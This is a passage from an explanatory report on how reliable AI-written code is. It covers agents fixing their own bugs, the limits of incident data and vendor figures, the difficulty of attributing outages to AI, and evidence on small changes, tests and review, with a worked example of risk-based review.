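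Agents now do part of the repair work as well. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), the agent that wrote the original change also opened the pull request for 69.6% of 263 verified fixes to agents' code, and people opened 27.4%. Xia and Miller, however, found that people made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. An agent that repairs its own code saves people time but may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault. Xia and Miller also found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher in one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was a fix were about 8% higher. The increase was similar for commits by people.

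### Incidents and outages

Counts of failures in live systems would measure reliability more directly than reverts or warnings, but good public data are scarce. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes security failures in deployed applications built by vibe coding. The researchers stopped collecting cases once they had established a pattern, so their examples show that such failures happen but not how often.

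Michels and colleagues also cite measurements from teams whose code review time rose by 441%. At the company with the output mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them is a reason to be cautious about dramatic figures. Measurements from teams often come from companies that sell tools for writing, reviewing or monitoring code, which may benefit from making AI look very productive or very risky. Michels and colleagues rank vendors' publications among their least trustworthy sources. Vendors' figures are most useful for suggesting what independent researchers should measure.

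The large share of new code written by AI is not evidence that AI makes services fail more often, although it may lead people to suspect AI when a service fails. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the company studied by He, Agarwal and colleagues were labeled as AI-written. If AI-written and handwritten changes there were equally likely to cause incidents, about nine in ten incidents caused by new code would still involve AI-written code.

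Investigators would have to trace an outage to a particular change and establish who or what wrote it before they could blame AI. They would also need to know how many AI-written and human-written changes did no harm to show that AI makes outages more common. Authorship can be hard to establish. Khosravani and Mockus found that searching for Claude Code's account as the author turned up only 3.3% of the commits that several methods together attributed to it.

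### Habits that may reduce escaped defects

Experts often recommend making small changes, writing tests before the code, and having someone other than the author review it. All three practices are sensible, but their measured benefits are narrower than the advice implies.

| Habit | What researchers have measured | What remains a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | New agent users solved more issues when they worked in steps | Keeping pull requests small so that fewer defects escape |
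| Tests agreed beforehand | People judged short functions more accurately after first checking two tests | Requiring more tests as the code grows, as He, Miller and colleagues suggest |
| Independent review | Agents' code needed more upkeep in projects that merged more changes without review | Setting targets for the depth of human review, as He, Agarwal and colleagues suggest |

Only the result for tests comes from a controlled experiment, which was small. For review, Xia and Miller found that each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review was associated with about 6% more upkeep for agents' code, relative to human code. "Upkeep" here means any later change to a line, including harmless ones. The six project characteristics they examined, including this one, together explained only 6% of the differences between projects. Projects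 that skip review may also be careless in other ways. At the company, by contrast, reverts did not become more common as human review declined.

Xia and Miller also describe weak testing as a possible risk, but their estimate doesn't support this. Projects that changed test files more often had slightly more upkeep, but the result was not significant. Counting changes to tests is a poor way to measure how well a project tests its code, so the result isn't a reason to write fewer tests.

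A team that can't review every change carefully can choose which ones to review closely. He, Agarwal and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may go through without human review. Suppose 40 of the 200 changes in the earlier example affect money or stored data. If checking misses 40% of defects everywhere, 3.2 of the 16 missed defects are in those 40 changes. The team could check those changes more closely and the rest less closely, so that it misses 15% of defects in the 40 and 45% in the others. The total missed would fall only slightly, to 15.6, but just 1.2 of those defects would be in changes that affect money or stored data. For the wholesaler, that could mean having a person check every change to invoice totals while an AI tool reviews changes to the colours of the discount screen.
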